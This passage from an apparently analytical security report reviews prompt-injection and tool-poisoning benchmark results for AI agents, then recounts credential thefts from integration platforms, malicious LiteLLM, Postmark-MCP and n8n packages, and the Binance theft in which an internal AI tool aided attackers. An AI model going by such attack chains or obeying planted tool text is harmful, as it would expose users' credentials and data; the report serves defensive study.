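Other developers have published less. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break them down by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates.

Some attacks exploit the way tools register with an agent, so they don't depend on fooling the model. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. For attacks that relied on the wording of a description, average success was 13 to 15 percentage points lower with the newer models in two conditions and the same in two others. Registration attacks still worked at least 94% of the time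 on average. Only a change to the standard or to the software that implements it is likely to prevent them.

### What the experiments leave out

Test agents usually have all the access an attack needs. Shaikh and Montaruli's agents could read files and send web requests, so a misled agent could steal the secret. The shop's support agent has no tool for uploading files, so the same attack would fail there even if the model followed the malicious instructions. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), which tested four models on 555 tasks, acknowledges that reviewing servers before installation, allowing only listed tools, confirming each call or restricting network traffic could all change the results. The experiments also don't include security staff, who might notice odd calls in a log and disconnect the server.

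Other omissions make the published rates too low. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can write new ones and keep trying. Shaikh and Montaruli note that their attacks derive from published techniques, so some models may have met similar ones in training. Single attempts against Mythos Preview as a computer-use agent succeeded 0.43% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be lower, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each failure.

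How people respond to approval prompts is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. An automated benchmark has no person to stop a bad call, which makes agents look more vulnerable than they might be in an office. But a researcher watching for an attack reads the prompt much more carefully than someone who has already approved many calls that day. Huang and colleagues observed that Claude Desktop and Cline showed the full details of a call only if the user scrolled sideways. They assumed that people approve out of habit, but did not measure how often.

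An attacker may also use false data, such as a wrong value in a payment, without planting any instructions. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack. If a customer sends the shop a convincing photograph of somebody else's broken lamp, the agent may issue a refund while following the shop's instructions exactly. A benchmark that checks whether an agent obeys planted instructions would not count this as a failure.

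## Breaches of integration platforms

Prompt injection experiments measure how often an attacker can get an agent to misuse a credential. In the main thefts from integration platforms that became public in 2025 and 2026, attackers seem to have stolen the credentials themselves, so the agents' resistance to prompt injection made little difference. These platforms store connections for many companies, so one breach can expose the tokens of all of them, including companies with no flaw in their own systems.

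### How the attacker got into Composio

Composio, an integration platform that lets agents act in their users' other apps, disclosed on 21 May 2026 that someone had broken into its internal systems. Its public bulletin, which it updated until 27 May, remains the main source on the breach (Composio, 2026).

The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one worked on an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connectors. From there, the attacker gained elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors and registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio executes tools. The attacker could then run any code in that sandbox.

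The monitoring tool was there for maintenance, but it gave access to systems that could change connectors. The bulletin does not explain whether the attacker misled the tool's model with planted text or exploited an ordinary bug, so the case is weak evidence about prompt injection. The attacker used the malicious tool definitions to run code and, as far as Composio reports, did not use them to mislead a model, so they don't seem to have been tool poisoning.

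The attacker also obtained OAuth tokens for the Gmail accounts of some Composio employees and used them to enter auxiliary systems that log people in by emailing them a link. Anyone who can read the mailbox can use the link, so even a read-only mail token can give access to other systems. Trend Micro describes how attackers had reached the hosting company Vercel earlier in the year through Google Workspace tokens held by another company, Context.ai.

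*The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) describes these events as a single chain that began when one employee's Gmail token gave access to the monitoring tool. Kapoor writes for Material Security, which sells protection against the misuse of OAuth tokens. Kapoor's order of events is plausible, but the bulletin doesn't give it and attributes the initial access to the repeated exploit attempts.

Composio judged the attacker to be highly skilled and probably helped by advanced AI, citing the speed of the attack and the attacker's knowledge of the company's systems. That may be right, but a breached company has an incentive to describe its attacker as formidable.

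### What leaked

Composio's list totals 5,042 leaked connections, which the company puts at about 0.3% of its active connections, implying between 1.4 and 2 million active connections overall. GitHub accounted for 5,001 of the leaked connections and Gmail for 12. Most other services had one each, and 19 of the 41 connections outside GitHub were Composio's own test accounts. The bulletin gives no reason for the concentration on GitHub. Depending on its scopes, a GitHub token may let the holder read or change a company's private code. One of the leaked tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

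The attacker also "likely had access to" a cache containing 5,241 Composio API keys, which customers' apps use to identify themselves to Composio. The company revoked the keys as a precaution and did not establish that anyone had copied them. Kapoor counts these keys and the 5,001 GitHub tokens together as "10,242 doors" and reports that the attackers exfiltrated both sets, a stronger claim than the bulletin makes.

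The sum could also understate the damage, because one Composio key may serve an app with many users, each with several connections. Composio's API used to return a connection's access token in readable form if the customer had turned off a setting that masks secrets, so someone with a stolen key for that customer's app could presumably have used it to collect the users' tokens. Since the breach, the API has redacted tokens regardless of the setting.

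Composio did not say what the attacker did with any of the credentials. In its FAQ, it said it was still investigating whether users' emails, messages or project data had leaked.

### Why deleting a connection leaves the token working

When a user removes a connection, the platform deletes its own copy of the token, but a stolen copy keeps working until the service that issued it, such as GitHub or Google, stops accepting it. To cancel an OAuth token, the platform has to send that service a revocation request, which Composio offers as a separate function. Composio advised customers to "Rotate, don't just delete". Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one.

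A company that responds to a breach by deleting the app registration first may lose the simplest way to cancel the app's tokens. Google refuses revocation requests for tokens that belong to a deleted or disabled registration, even though the tokens still pass Google's checks. It also refuses these requests when a company's administrator approved the app for the whole organisation, so the administrator has to remove the app by hand.

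API keys are even harder for a platform to revoke, because a user usually creates a key on the service's own website and pastes it into the platform, and many services give the platform no way to cancel a key it did not issue. Composio could revoke API keys at only a handful of services, among them Vercel, Cloudflare and Elasticsearch. For most others, it had to ask its customers to ask their users to log in to each service and replace the key. It also wrote to more than 50 providers, including OpenAI, Notion and Shopify, so that they could find and revoke exposed credentials.

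Composio revoked the tokens it could across roughly 100 toolkits, its word for connectors. It put the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%. Its bulletin doesn't make clear whether that share includes API keys, most of which Composio says it could not revoke. Even 1% of Composio's connections would be about 17,000.

Revoking credentials also disrupts legitimate users. Composio gave customers until 11 pm Pacific time on 23 May to create new Composio keys, and then began deleting every key more than a day old. Any app that still relied on an old key stopped working. The company also restricted existing keys to the internet addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the attack, so it refused some customers with valid keys because their address had changed. Users had to reconnect the accounts whose tokens Composio had revoked.

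These drawbacks help explain why Composio began with the GitHub tokens it knew about and deleted nearly everything only after more than two days. Revoking all the keys on the first day would have been safer for users' data, but it would have taken down many customers' products over a leak that, on the confirmed figures, affected 0.3% of connections.

### The companies that built on Composio

Many of the people whose credentials were at risk had probably never heard of Composio. They had connected GitHub or Slack to another product, whose developer used Composio to manage those connections.

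Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes how the breach affected one such developer, whose product runs AI agents. Late on 21 May, Composio indicated that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers, and Hyperagent notified them the next day. On 23 May, Hyperagent found more unusual activity connected with its Composio account. Composio now thought that other tokens might be exposed too, from as early as 06:00 UTC on 21 May. That was about two hours before the period in which it had told customers to check their GitHub activity. Hyperagent then switched off all its Composio integrations.

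Hyperagent independently confirmed that the OAuth tokens Composio had reported as revoked no longer worked. It told users that neither company could cancel API keys they had entered by hand, such as Vercel keys. However, Composio's bulletin lists Vercel among the services where it had revoked keys by the morning of 24 May. A user who followed Hyperagent's advice and replaced the key would have been safe whether or not Composio had revoked the old one.

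Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, used Composio for its Slack agent and for a workflow product. It disabled both features, revoked its own credentials with Composio, and "attempted to revoke" its customers' credentials. Mintlify had built its GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so Composio never had those tokens. Since GitHub made up 99% of the confirmed leak, this decision probably spared Mintlify's customers the worst of the breach.

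Hatz AI, a third customer, reports in *Composio Tool Deprecation* that Composio's first message, received on 23 May, indicated that the breach had not affected Hatz. Late the same day, Composio recommended that all its customers replace their API keys and reset every connected account. Hatz disabled the integrations and revoked keys "where possible".

All three companies moved away from Composio, at least for a time, but the credentials still had to be stored somewhere. Hyperagent encouraged users to connect services through its own product, which then stores the credentials. Hatz sent users of Salesforce, Slack and several other services to those companies' own MCP servers. For Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn and three others, it had no official replacement and suggested that Zapier or Make might offer one. Zapier and Make are also integration platforms, so users who switched to them would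 still have had their tokens held by a company that stores tokens for many other customers.

### Salesloft Drift

Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. From 8 August 2025 at the latest until at least 18 August, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

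*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine. The attacker did not have to mislead the chat agent either. The agent is relevant because its integration needed standing access to customer records, and one vendor held that access for hundreds of companies.

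The attacker exported large volumes of records, including user lists, sales prospects and support cases, then searched them for secrets such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to collect credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find credentials because people paste logs and settings into them when asking for help.

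The theft could therefore spread well beyond the scopes of the stolen tokens. A Drift token might permit only reading Salesforce, but if a support case contained an Amazon key, the attacker could use that key against another system. Revoking the Drift token would not disable the Amazon key. Google told affected companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found, which is slower than revoking a token. The attacker deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could check what had been taken.

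Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This stopped the attacker from reusing the tokens. But it came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so it may have been too late to protect much of the data.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, and Google's report of 26 August repeated this. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, 19 days after their first known use, and advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

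### A similar theft at Klue

In June 2026, an attacker stole Salesforce tokens from Klue, which makes software for tracking a company's competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that the attacker used a GitHub access token, compromised some time earlier, to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike, the security company that Klue hired to investigate, could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

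This theft lasted about a day. The attacker began on 11 June, Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity on 12 June, and Klue shut down the affected service and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Klue has since banned the type of GitHub token involved and replaced it with credentials that expire quickly. A stolen credential of this kind would have been useless once it expired, but an attacker who acted at once might still have been able to use it.

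### Trigger.dev and the breaches of late 2026

Trigger.dev is a workflow platform on which developers run AI workflows and other background jobs. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), its notice of 1 November 2026, reported that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of "a subset of organizations". Environment variables are settings a program receives when it runs, and developers commonly keep API keys and database passwords in them. Trigger.dev said it had blocked the exploit, had emailed the owners of all the affected accounts with steps to take, and would post updates on its status page.

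The notice does not give the number of organisations, the dates of the attack, the nature of the exploit or the way Trigger.dev discovered it. It also does not state whether the variables were encrypted or whether anyone had used the keys in them. An affected customer therefore could not tell from the notice which days of its logs to search, though the emails may have contained more detail.

Trigger.dev was much more open after an attack on its code repositories in November 2025, when it published a timeline accurate to the second. The hosting company Railway, which attackers breached in October 2026, took 20 days to publish a detailed account, in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). A short first notice is reasonable during an investigation, and it may be better than a long one that turns out to be wrong.

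Trigger.dev's notice does not link the November breach to a known flaw from August. OSV's *CVE-2026-73659* (2026) describes the August flaw, which let a logged-in Trigger.dev customer read and write other customers' stored objects until version 4.5.0 fixed it. The notice concerns environment variables, not stored objects. The August flaw shows that the separation between customers had failed before, but not how it failed in November.

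*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) suggests a motive by placing the breach in a run of attacks in which hackers stole keys for AI models to run the models at somebody else's expense. Railway had similarly described its own breach, in *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), as one of a series of attacks on platform companies. These accounts don't prove that the same people carried out all the attacks.

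*Security incident* (2026), by the automation platform Apify, reports that on 9 and 10 November someone used a compromised credential to obtain account credentials from the platform and then entered customers' accounts. Apify noticed on 11 November. It found no sign that the attacker could use connections to outside services, but revoked some of them as a precaution.

Apify now stores its own API tokens only as hashes. A hash is a value computed from a token that lets Apify check the token a customer presents, but a thief can't work out the token from it. Hashing is a good defence for credentials that a platform only has to check, but it can't protect a GitHub token or Stripe key that the platform has to send in its original form to another service.

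On 4 December, Voiceflow, a platform for building agents, announced that someone had exported customers' project information, possibly including API credentials and other secrets. According to Pingoru's copy of the notice, *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026), the company was still investigating whether the intruder had also reached conversation transcripts. Voiceflow advised customers to replace or revoke any credentials that might be affected.

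### Entry, detection and revocation compared

| Breach | Entry point | Credentials reached | Time to detection | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Not covered in Google's report | OAuth tokens for Salesforce and for some email accounts | Confirmed 11 days after the first known theft | 12 days for Salesforce tokens, 19 for email tokens |
| Composio, May 2026 | Internal agentic monitoring tool | 5,042 connections, and possibly 5,241 Composio API keys | Not stated, but public within about 13 hours of the earliest possible exposure | Known leaked connections "immediately", suspect keys after about two days, all older keys from the third day |
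| Klue, June 2026 | Stolen GitHub token | OAuth tokens, including Salesforce access and refresh tokens | One day | Same morning |
| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | An exploit the notice does not describe | Environment variables | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apify, November 2026 | Compromised credential | Apify account credentials | One to two days | Some outside connections by the day after detection |

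The detection times are probably underestimates, because each count starts with the first activity investigators know of. Klue's attacker had the GitHub token before 11 June, perhaps long before. The detection dates also mark different events. Salesloft's is the day it confirmed a breach, and it may have suspected one earlier.

In the Klue breach, Salesforce, where the attacker used the stolen tokens, raised the alarm. Copying a token doesn't change it, so the theft can leave few signs at the integration platform. Using the token sends requests to the service that issued it, which may notice a sudden bulk export or an unfamiliar network address. A platform that stores connections to a hundred services therefore depends partly on the companies running them to notice misuse, and many of those companies will be less watchful than Salesforce.

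How quickly credentials were revoked seems to have depended largely on what kind the attacker had reached. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens together because a single service had issued them. Composio had to deal with around 100 services with different rules. Trigger.dev was in a worse position than either, since an environment variable can contain anything, and the platform may not know which service a given string belongs to or how to cancel it. Trigger.dev probably emailed instructions because only customers could be relied on to know this.

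Nearly everything known about these breaches comes from the breached companies or investigators they hired. Klue gave CrowdStrike access to all its systems, but Klue's chief executive wrote the published summary. Google's report on Drift is more independent because Google was not a Drift customer, although Salesloft later hired Mandiant, which is part of Google, to help investigate. A company may also truthfully report that it found no evidence of misuse when it had few logs that could have shown any.

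Early reassurances from vendors have proved unreliable. Salesloft's statement that only Salesforce customers were affected turned out to be wrong, as did Composio's first message to Hatz, and the known scope of both breaches grew within days. An attacker who has a customer's key can keep using it while the customer waits for confirmation before replacing it.

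## Malicious packages and leaked gateway keys

A company that runs its own gateway or workflow platform doesn't depend on Composio or Salesloft to protect its tokens, but it installs code that strangers wrote. Most of that code comes in packages that programmers download from public collections such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Since September 2025, attackers have used malicious packages against users of an MCP server, users of a workflow platform and, twice, users of the gateway LiteLLM.

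### Why a package can read its host's secrets

When a program loads a package, the package's code normally runs as part of that program, with the same permissions. If the program can read a key from its settings or decrypt a password, so can the package. Many programs have few secrets worth stealing, but a gateway needs a working key for every model provider it calls.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker who controls a LiteLLM server can get, including the administrator's master key, the database login and every provider key. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the secret needed to decrypt them is on the same machine.

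LiteLLM also runs on machines whose owners never chose to install it. An agent framework or MCP server can list LiteLLM as a dependency, a package it needs to work, and the installer then downloads it automatically. According to Okta, which sells identity software, LiteLLM was downloaded 96 million times in the month before the first attack.

### The March 2026 releases

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. They got the publishing token through Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. According to The Hacker News (2026), Aqua had replaced only some of its credentials after an earlier intrusion, so the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, still had access and put malicious code into Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages its code, where the scanner could read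 the token. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) also reports that the token was exposed through Trivy before the two uploads.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway program. In version 1.82.8, it also ran whenever a Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* adds that the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes and left a backdoor, so the attackers might still have access after the package is removed.

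Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. In a follow-up, LiteLLM says that it and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, and it tells users to treat any earlier installation as suspect. That window is sensible for checking a machine because it covers both accounts.

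FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch thought the attackers very probably controlled that account. A user who checked the project's own channel for news could have been falsely reassured.

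### How much damage the March attack did

The largest claim, that the attackers took over 300 GB of data, comes from the attackers, and Okta notes that they gave no evidence for it. Okta estimates that there were "hundreds of thousands" of malicious downloads, which it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation from the monthly total. At 96 million downloads a month, there would be only about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes across all versions. Okta's estimate depends on the longer window it used, which ends at 16:00.

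In August, the security company CloudSEK published an index of about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News stresses that this is not a count of victims. A high-confidence match means a file probably came from an organisation's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it. CloudSEK attributes the files to TeamPCP's wider campaign, so some may have come from machines that ran Trivy but never installed LiteLLM.

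InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* presents a separate analysis by the security company Hudson Rock, which obtained an archive of 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. The nearly identical file counts suggest that the two companies had the same material, so their agreement is better evidence for the attribution method than for where the data came from. Attribution is also difficult. One set of files contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the files came from AdsWizz, a subsidiary. Many other files contain working secrets but nothing that identifies their owners, so nobody can warn them.

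Confirmed harm from the LiteLLM packages is much narrower. The AI start-up Mercor said the malicious versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have Mercor's data, but Fortune (2026) could not establish how the gang got it. Other known victims, including the security company Checkmarx and the European Commission, lost credentials or data through Trivy.

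The stolen keys remained dangerous for months. In July, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use them long after the theft. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### LiteLLM's own key and the October release

The second attack began with a leaked LiteLLM key, according to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's own deployment of its Agent Platform. LiteLLM used this platform, which is separate from its gateway, to run coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the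 master key.

On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform. The platform stored a GitHub token because its agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker could perform sensitive actions without a second check.

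The attacker then made LiteLLM's build system send out its secrets by adding code to internal repositories. These secrets included two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for other internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI models.

| Credential | Whose it was | What it gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform master key | LiteLLM | The company's Agent Platform and the GitHub token stored there |
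| Owner's GitHub token | Owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation | All the company's repositories and the secrets in its build system |
| Two engineers' GitHub tokens | LiteLLM engineers | Starting and approving a release |
| Credentials on machines that ran 1.107.0 | LiteLLM's users | The users' cloud accounts, AI models and other systems |

To publish a malicious version, the attacker first tried to change the release system through normal review, but failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the review rules and pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, starting the release with one engineer's token and approving it with the other's. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could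 have removed the rule anyway.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates the release of version 1.107.0 on PyPI to 11:39 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, but PyPI did not quarantine it until 13:23. The malicious Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the gateway, stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

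In March, users of the official Docker image were safe, but this time the image was malicious too. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the release. A signature shows which pipeline produced a file, so checking it would not have revealed that the pipeline had used the wrong source code. The malware collected much the same kinds of secrets as in March, plus passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

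Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

The 49,000 downloads happened in about an hour and three quarters. The same rate in March would have produced around 19,000 downloads in 40 minutes, or 85,000 in three hours. The comparison is rough, because download habits may have changed in between, but it suggests Okta's estimate for March was too high.

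### The fake Postmark server

Postmark, an email service, publishes an MCP server that lets agents send mail. In September 2025, a developer with no role at Postmark published a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address.

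The added line was in the server's code and took effect after the model had asked for an email to be sent. The model could not see the extra recipient, and the server would have sent the copies even if the model had resisted every prompt injection. This was therefore not tool poisoning, although parts of Koi's report read as if the agent had obeyed an instruction to copy the emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also classes the package as malicious code from version 1.0.16 onwards.

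The malicious Postmark-MCP server had been copying emails for about eight days when Koi reported it. The package first appeared on 15 September and the malicious version two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* wrongly reports that the server forwarded emails "for months". The mistake probably comes from Koi's warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, which doesn't fit a package that was ten days old.

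Koi acknowledges that its figures for the impact are also guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total. Automated scanners may have made many of those downloads, and nobody has published a count of stolen emails. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies would go on sending emails to the developer until their users removed them.

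### Malicious add-ons for n8n

n8n users can add connectors written by other people, called community nodes, which n8n installs as npm packages. Raj and Plate (2026), in *n8mare on auth street*, found nine malicious ones in January 2026. They took apart one that posed as a connector for Google Ads. It appeared in n8n's editor alongside the built-in connectors and asked for credentials in an ordinary-looking form.

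n8n encrypted those credentials and saved them as usual. When the workflow ran, n8n decrypted them and passed them to the add-on, as it would for any connector, and the add-on sent them to the attacker. They included a refresh token. The encryption was sound, but it protects credentials only while they are stored.

In Raj and Plate's account, the add-on stole only the Google Ads credentials its user had entered and some details about the machine. It could have taken much more, because n8n runs community nodes without a sandbox and gives them the same permissions it has. If the shop installed such an add-on for its marketing team, the add-on could also access the Stripe key.

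The most popular of the nine had 3,498 weekly downloads, but Raj and Plate name no victims and don't know how many n8n servers use community nodes. Another had 77 versions and only 80 weekly downloads, which automated copying alone could produce. Attackers have kept trying. OSV's *MAL-2026-10774* (2026) records a package from July that posed as an n8n add-on and gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

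### Which measures would have mattered

| Case | Pinned versions | Prompt revocation | Secrets kept out of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Would have kept the bad versions out | Would have limited later use of stolen keys | Would have left less to steal |
| LiteLLM, October | Would have kept the bad version out | Would have stopped the attack at its first step | Would have left less to steal |
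| Postmark copy | Only for users of an earlier version | Little effect | No effect on the copied emails |
| n8n add-ons | Little effect | Would have ended use of stolen tokens | Would have helped if the add-on never received the token |

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version instead of the newest. It protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image in March because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. But a version label can be redirected to different code. TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component, so a company that had pinned a label could still have received malicious code. Pinning a cryptographic hash of the contents avoids this. In October, the Docker label "main-stable" also led to the malicious image.

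Pinning does not protect against a package that is malicious from its first version, as the Google Ads add-on seems to have been. The Hacker News (2026) relays advice to disable community nodes on self-hosted n8n servers. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it delays fixes for flaws such as Ni8mare, so a company that waits needs an exception for urgent fixes.

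Revoking the master key promptly would have made the most difference in October. If LiteLLM had revoked it in May, the attacker could not have used it to reach the GitHub token. Removing the file from public view was not enough, because anyone could have copied the key before then. Similarly, the March attack happened because Aqua did not fully replace its credentials.

If a vault hands a provider key to the gateway, malware in the gateway can still copy it. A credential broker, a service that attaches the key to each request outside the gateway, would prevent this, but the malware could still send requests through the broker until someone removed the malware. The Postmark copy did not need to steal a key, because its users had given it permission to send their mail.

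## How a compromised middle layer turns an agent's action into harm

Suppose the shop discovers that it has paid a refund it did not owe, or that a stranger has its customer records. This could have happened in five different ways. An attacker may have stolen a credential and bypassed the support agent. The agent may have made the right request, but a workflow or tool did something else. Text that the agent read may have changed what it was trying to do. The integration platform may have mixed up two customers' data. Or an agent with no instruction to harm the shop may have found a tool that should have required a login.

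| Route | What the shop's staff see | What the workflow log shows | Record that would reveal the fault | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Nothing, until money or data is missing | No run at all | The outside service's own log, with calls that match no run | Several large thefts |
| Altered workflow or tool | A normal success message | A correct request and a success reply | The outside service's record of what it actually did | Malicious packages, with no count of victims |
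| Changed intent | A closed ticket | A valid call that the agent chose | The text the agent read, next to the call it made | Demonstrations |
| Another customer's data | A plausible answer, perhaps slightly odd | A valid request and a success reply | The platform's record of who asked and who owned the data | One exposure at a large vendor |
| Exposed tool | Nothing | Perhaps a call to an unfamiliar address | The exposed tool's access log | One incident, which fits only partly |

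The workflow log alone is rarely enough to detect misuse. It doesn't show what a thief does with a copied key, and a call that the agent made for a bad reason looks like any other. Someone has to compare the log with a record from another system, such as Stripe's list of refunds.

Shared keys make that comparison harder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. If the shop's support agent and its bookkeeping script use the same Stripe key, Stripe's log shows which key was used for a refund, but not which program issued it.

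### Stolen credentials and Binance's own AI tool

In the Drift and Composio thefts, the attackers took genuine tokens, so they did not need to mislead an agent. The shop could look for this kind of theft by checking that every refund in Stripe's records has a matching run on the workflow platform.

Attackers also used stolen credentials to take about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, but one of Binance's own AI tools had helped them earlier in the attack. Constantin (2026) summarises the company's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

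Their next target was an engineer looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer through a recruitment platform. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

The attackers used this engineer's machine and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers on 20 October. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's wallet transactions. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that they moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets in four minutes. They then moved bitcoin and other currencies.

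These accounts mention the AI tool at only one step and don't explain what it did there. It may have had permission to change the developers' machines, or it may only have helped the attackers find their way around. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) stresses that the company's findings are preliminary and do not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

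Ori Segal, whose company Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, considers the tool the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says none of the other steps required a model. Those steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy code.

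That seems right, based on the published sequence of events. Criminals were using fake recruiters and malicious downloads long before language models existed. But that doesn't settle whether the theft would have succeeded without the tool. The tool's importance depends on whether it was the attackers' only way to get from the second engineer's computer to the wallet developers' systems or merely saved them some time.

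An attacker who controls an employee's computer is also hard to spot in an AI tool's log, because the requests come from a real account on a known machine. In the shop, someone who controlled a support worker's laptop could ask the agent for customer records, and staff reading the log would see an ordinary request from a colleague. The best clue might be a request unrelated to that colleague's work.

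### Tools that do something other than what the agent asked

Suppose the broken lamp was one item in a larger order. The agent correctly requests a refund for the lamp, but someone has altered the workflow to refund the whole order and report success. The customer is pleased and the staff see a completed refund, so the fault shows up only when someone compares the amount the agent requested with the amount in Stripe's record.

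The fake Postmark server, which secretly blind-copied emails to an extra address, is the clearest public example. A log of the agent's calls would have listed only the intended recipients. The extra address would probably have appeared in Postmark's record of sent mail, where few people would have had reason to look. The malicious n8n add-ons are another example.

Having a person approve the agent's request doesn't help much against this kind of fault. The person would approve a refund for the lamp, and the workflow would still refund the whole order.

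### Text that changes what the agent does

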